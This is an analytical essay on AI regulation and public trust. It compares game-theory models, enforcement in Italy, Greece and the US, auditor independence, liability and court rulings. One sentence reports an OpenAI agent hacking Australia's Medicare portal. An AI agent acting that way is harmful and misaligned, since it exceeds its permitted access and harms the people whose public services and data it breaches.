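*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking a developer less often. In its numerical example, a developer earns 3.5 per round from a safe product and 3.9 from an unsafe one if the user never checks. A user who checks every time leaves after the first bad experience, so the unsafe product earns an average of only 0.39 per round over ten rounds. If more than about 11% of users always check (0.4 / 3.51) and the rest never do, the safe product earns more. The official penalty is 0.1, much less than the 0.5 that safety costs, so nearly all the pressure on developers comes from customers leaving. That pressure weakens as the cost of checking rises. At the highest cost in one set of runs, most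 users eventually abandoned AI and developers stopped making it safe.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the roles of user, developer and regulator. In single-round games, making trust depend on the regulator's record encouraged good behaviour when OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three roles, but led to low trust when Mistral Large did. Neither model is a reliable stand-in for people, but the difference in results shows that the benefits of conditional trust depend on how the players behave.

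All these models show how oversight could work, but the researchers chose the numbers, so the results are not evidence that it does. A regulator that earns more when people use more AI also has a reason to promote the industry. The same conflict of interest damaged Britain's agriculture ministry and Japan's former nuclear regulator. Most importantly, the models assume that unsafe AI harms the person who chose to use it. Giving up AI would not have protected the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent hacked.

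### Low-trust and high-trust countries compared

Italy is the clearest example of a country with low political trust taking strong action. In March 2023 its data protection authority, an independent body, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The company restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer information about how it uses personal data, and a way to object to the use of that data for training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company appealed.

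Italy's data protection authority could oversee the company without the trust of most Italians, because it had European data protection law to enforce and a few competent lawyers, and the company wanted to keep its Italian customers.

It had less control over those customers. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. More Italians also used tools that hide a person's location, which would have let them reach ChatGPT despite the ban. Evasion can therefore spread among users within days, even when the company complies.

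The Chinese developer DeepSeek was harder to influence. When the Italian authority asked how it handled personal data in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had also published models that anyone could download, and an order to the company could not remove copies from people's computers.

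In Greece, where only 22% of people trust their country to regulate AI effectively, the data protection authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. Two years later it fined Greece's own migration ministry €175,000 over surveillance systems in camps for asylum seekers. A regulator that fines its own government gives sceptical citizens a good reason to believe it is independent.

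Greece also shares much of the work with the European Commission, which oversees the most capable models in Greece just as it does in Denmark. National authorities must still police many uses of AI, such as hiring, and their independence isn't guaranteed. In 2023 the Greek parliament replaced several members of the authority investigating a phone-tapping scandal while the authority was considering fining the national intelligence service.

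Denmark and Romania are both subject to EU law, but in spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*). If EU oversight of the leading models works, both populations benefit from it equally. The difference in trust would matter more if a national agency had to persuade people to stop using a dangerous product.

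Singapore has the opposite problem, because trust is high but independent checks on the government are limited. *The Nature of Public Trust in Government* (2016), published in ETHOS, a journal of Singapore's civil service college, describes trust in the government as having been high for years. Norris counts Singapore as a closed society and notes that the same party has governed since independence. But Singapore is the main exception among closed societies, with an effective civil service and little corruption, so much of the trust is probably warranted.

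Even a capable government can misuse trust. Singapore's officials told people that data from the country's COVID-19 app would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, in response to a question from a member of parliament, a minister admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The government soon passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes. In a society that relies on trust, people may ask too few such questions. Singapore's approach to AI is based largely on guidance and voluntary testing, which works well only if companies are honest or someone checks.

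The table adds Germany, India and the United States. The trust figures come from different questions, so they are only a rough guide to how the countries rank.

| Country | Trust | Main legal powers | Notable enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 22% trust their country to regulate AI | EU AI Act and data protection law | Fines for Clearview AI and the migration ministry |
| Romania | 25% trust parliament | The same EU laws | No prominent case against an AI developer |
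| Italy | Political trust far below Nordic levels | The same EU laws | Orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| United States | 44% trust their country to regulate AI | Export controls and state laws; no general federal AI law | Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models |
| Germany | About two-thirds or more trust their country to regulate AI | The same EU laws | Berlin's data protection authority reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal |
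| Denmark | 67% trust parliament | The same EU laws | No prominent case against an AI developer |
| Singapore | 81% trust their government to regulate AI | Voluntary AI guidance; binding laws on personal data and online falsehoods | No prominent case against an AI developer |
| India | 89% trust their country to regulate AI | Data protection law with fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees | New and largely untested enforcement board |

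Low-trust countries seem to have enforced their rules at least as vigorously as high-trust ones. This shows that a distrusted state can sometimes act against a powerful AI company, but not that distrust leads to enforcement. Eight countries are too few to establish a link, especially since five share the same European laws, and Italy and Greece are in the table partly because their cases are well known. One determined official or a larger budget could explain a fine, and a popular fine could raise trust. Counting fines also misses companies that complied without being fined, which may happen more often where trust is high.

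India shows that credible oversight also requires enough investigators, even where trust is high and fines are large. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that could save 100 million rupees a year by ignoring the data protection law, but would risk the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and another 1 billion in lost reputation. Complying saves the company money only if the yearly chance of being caught and punished for a breach is above 2.9% (100 million / 3.5 billion). A board with too few investigators could miss even that low threshold, and the trust of 89% of Indians would not make up for the shortage.

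### American oversight in 2026

The United States shows that a distrusted government can take drastic action against an AI developer. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

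The withdrawal lasted 19 days. It did not depend on public trust, because only one company had to comply and the government could legally compel it. This worked for the narrow task of removing a model from the market.

It is much harder to say whether the decision was right. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government could publish its criteria and still keep dangerous test results secret. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government would treat another company's model the same way, so they may assume it would or wouldn't depending on whether they support the president.

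The administration has also turned to outside auditors. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

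A field experiment in India suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor strongly affects what the auditor reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%.

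For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The experiment is encouraging for low-trust societies because the new rules made auditors more honest without first raising trust. It also suggests that an AI company should not choose its own auditor. However, AI audits would be harder to check than pollution audits, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney. A second AI auditor would need the same access to the model and might reasonably interpret its behaviour differently.

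Congress is considering stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they rely on the regulator's judgement:

| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
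| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act depends most on public trust, because every release would have the government's approval and people might suspect that the company had bought it. The SAFE AI Act relies less on a single decision, because victims could still sue if the evaluators missed a danger. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

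All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. In Britain and Japan, trust in food and nuclear regulators recovered only after governments separated regulation from promotion. Leaving state laws in place is a better safeguard, since officials in California or New York could still act if a new president weakened the federal regulator.

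Anthropic has circulated its own bill, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. This would protect companies from a politically motivated order like the one Anthropic may have feared in June. But it would make it hard for the government to respond quickly, especially if the evidence was technical and the danger was serious but not clearly imminent. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would also override some state laws, although the company planned to rewrite that part.

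### AI as a replacement for distrusted officials

Some people who distrust their institutions may welcome AI as a replacement for officials they consider corrupt. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would make public contracts free of corruption. Three months later, prosecutors accused the heads of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging contracts. Replacing officials with AI still required the public to trust the people who controlled it.

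It is uncertain how common this attitude is. A 2024 study of content moderation by Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar showed that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which analysed the views of 40,960 people in 24 countries, cites this study and suggests that the same mechanism may explain why some people think AI is good for humanity. But this explanation could not be tested with its data, because the survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution.

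Romania partly fits the idea that people welcome AI because they distrust the authorities. On a seven-point scale, Romanians' trust in AI averaged 4.1 and Danes' averaged 3.8, although Romanians trust their parliament much less. But Lucau and colleagues also report that Romanians rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate than Danes did (4.2, compared with 3.7). People who welcomed AI because they distrusted the authorities would be unlikely to rate the safeguards more favorably.

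The samples may explain some of the difference, since 56% of the Romanians had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danes, and online surveys in emerging economies tend to include too many young and urban people. A different survey found that only 55% of Romanians viewed robots and AI at work positively, compared with 86% of Danes.

People who see AI as less corrupt than the government might use it more when the regulator fails, and they might take an order to withdraw a popular model as proof that officials were protecting themselves. If this attitude is common, it creates a problem that the game-theory models leave out, because in those models a lax regulator drives sceptical users away from AI.

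### Which substitutes work without trust

A substitute replaces trust only if it changes what companies do even when the public thinks badly of everyone involved. Most of them do this for some tasks and merely move trust to someone else for others:

| Substitute | What it can do without public trust | Whom people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Make a company pay or stop | Judges and their technical experts |
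| Rival agencies | Expose each other's mistakes | At least one of the agencies |
| Outside auditors | Find faults that a company missed or hid | Whoever chooses and pays the auditors |
| Published tests | Let other experts repeat the work | Those experts |
| Liability | Give companies a financial reason to prevent harm | Judges, who decide what caused the harm |
| Delegation to the EU | Keep oversight going when a national government is weak | EU officials |

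Liability comes closest to working without trust, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even if it distrusts the regulator. But liability deters too little when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $200 million to eliminate the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, and would give insurers their own reason to inspect developers.

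Published tests also reduce the need for trust, provided that independent experts can get the same access to the model and repeat the tests. If only the developer or the government can run a test, people have to take the published score on trust. Publishing every question, however, would let developers train their models to pass.

A state can obey a court ruling that many of its citizens reject. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election days after confirming the first-round result. It cited evidence of a manipulated online campaign in favour of Călin Georgescu, who had come first. The state obeyed and held a new election in May 2025, but many of Georgescu's supporters regarded the ruling as a coup. If a court ordered a company to withdraw a popular AI model, many people might reject that ruling too, but the company would still have to switch the model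 off.

None of these substitutes can persuade millions of people to act within hours. A court ruling or an audit takes too long, and a warning from Brussels may not reach people who follow only local news. A low-trust government should therefore rely on tested shutdown procedures and automatic updates wherever it can. Where people still have to act on a warning, it could agree in advance with hospitals, banks and local authorities on who will deliver it, since many people who ignore a minister would listen to their doctor.
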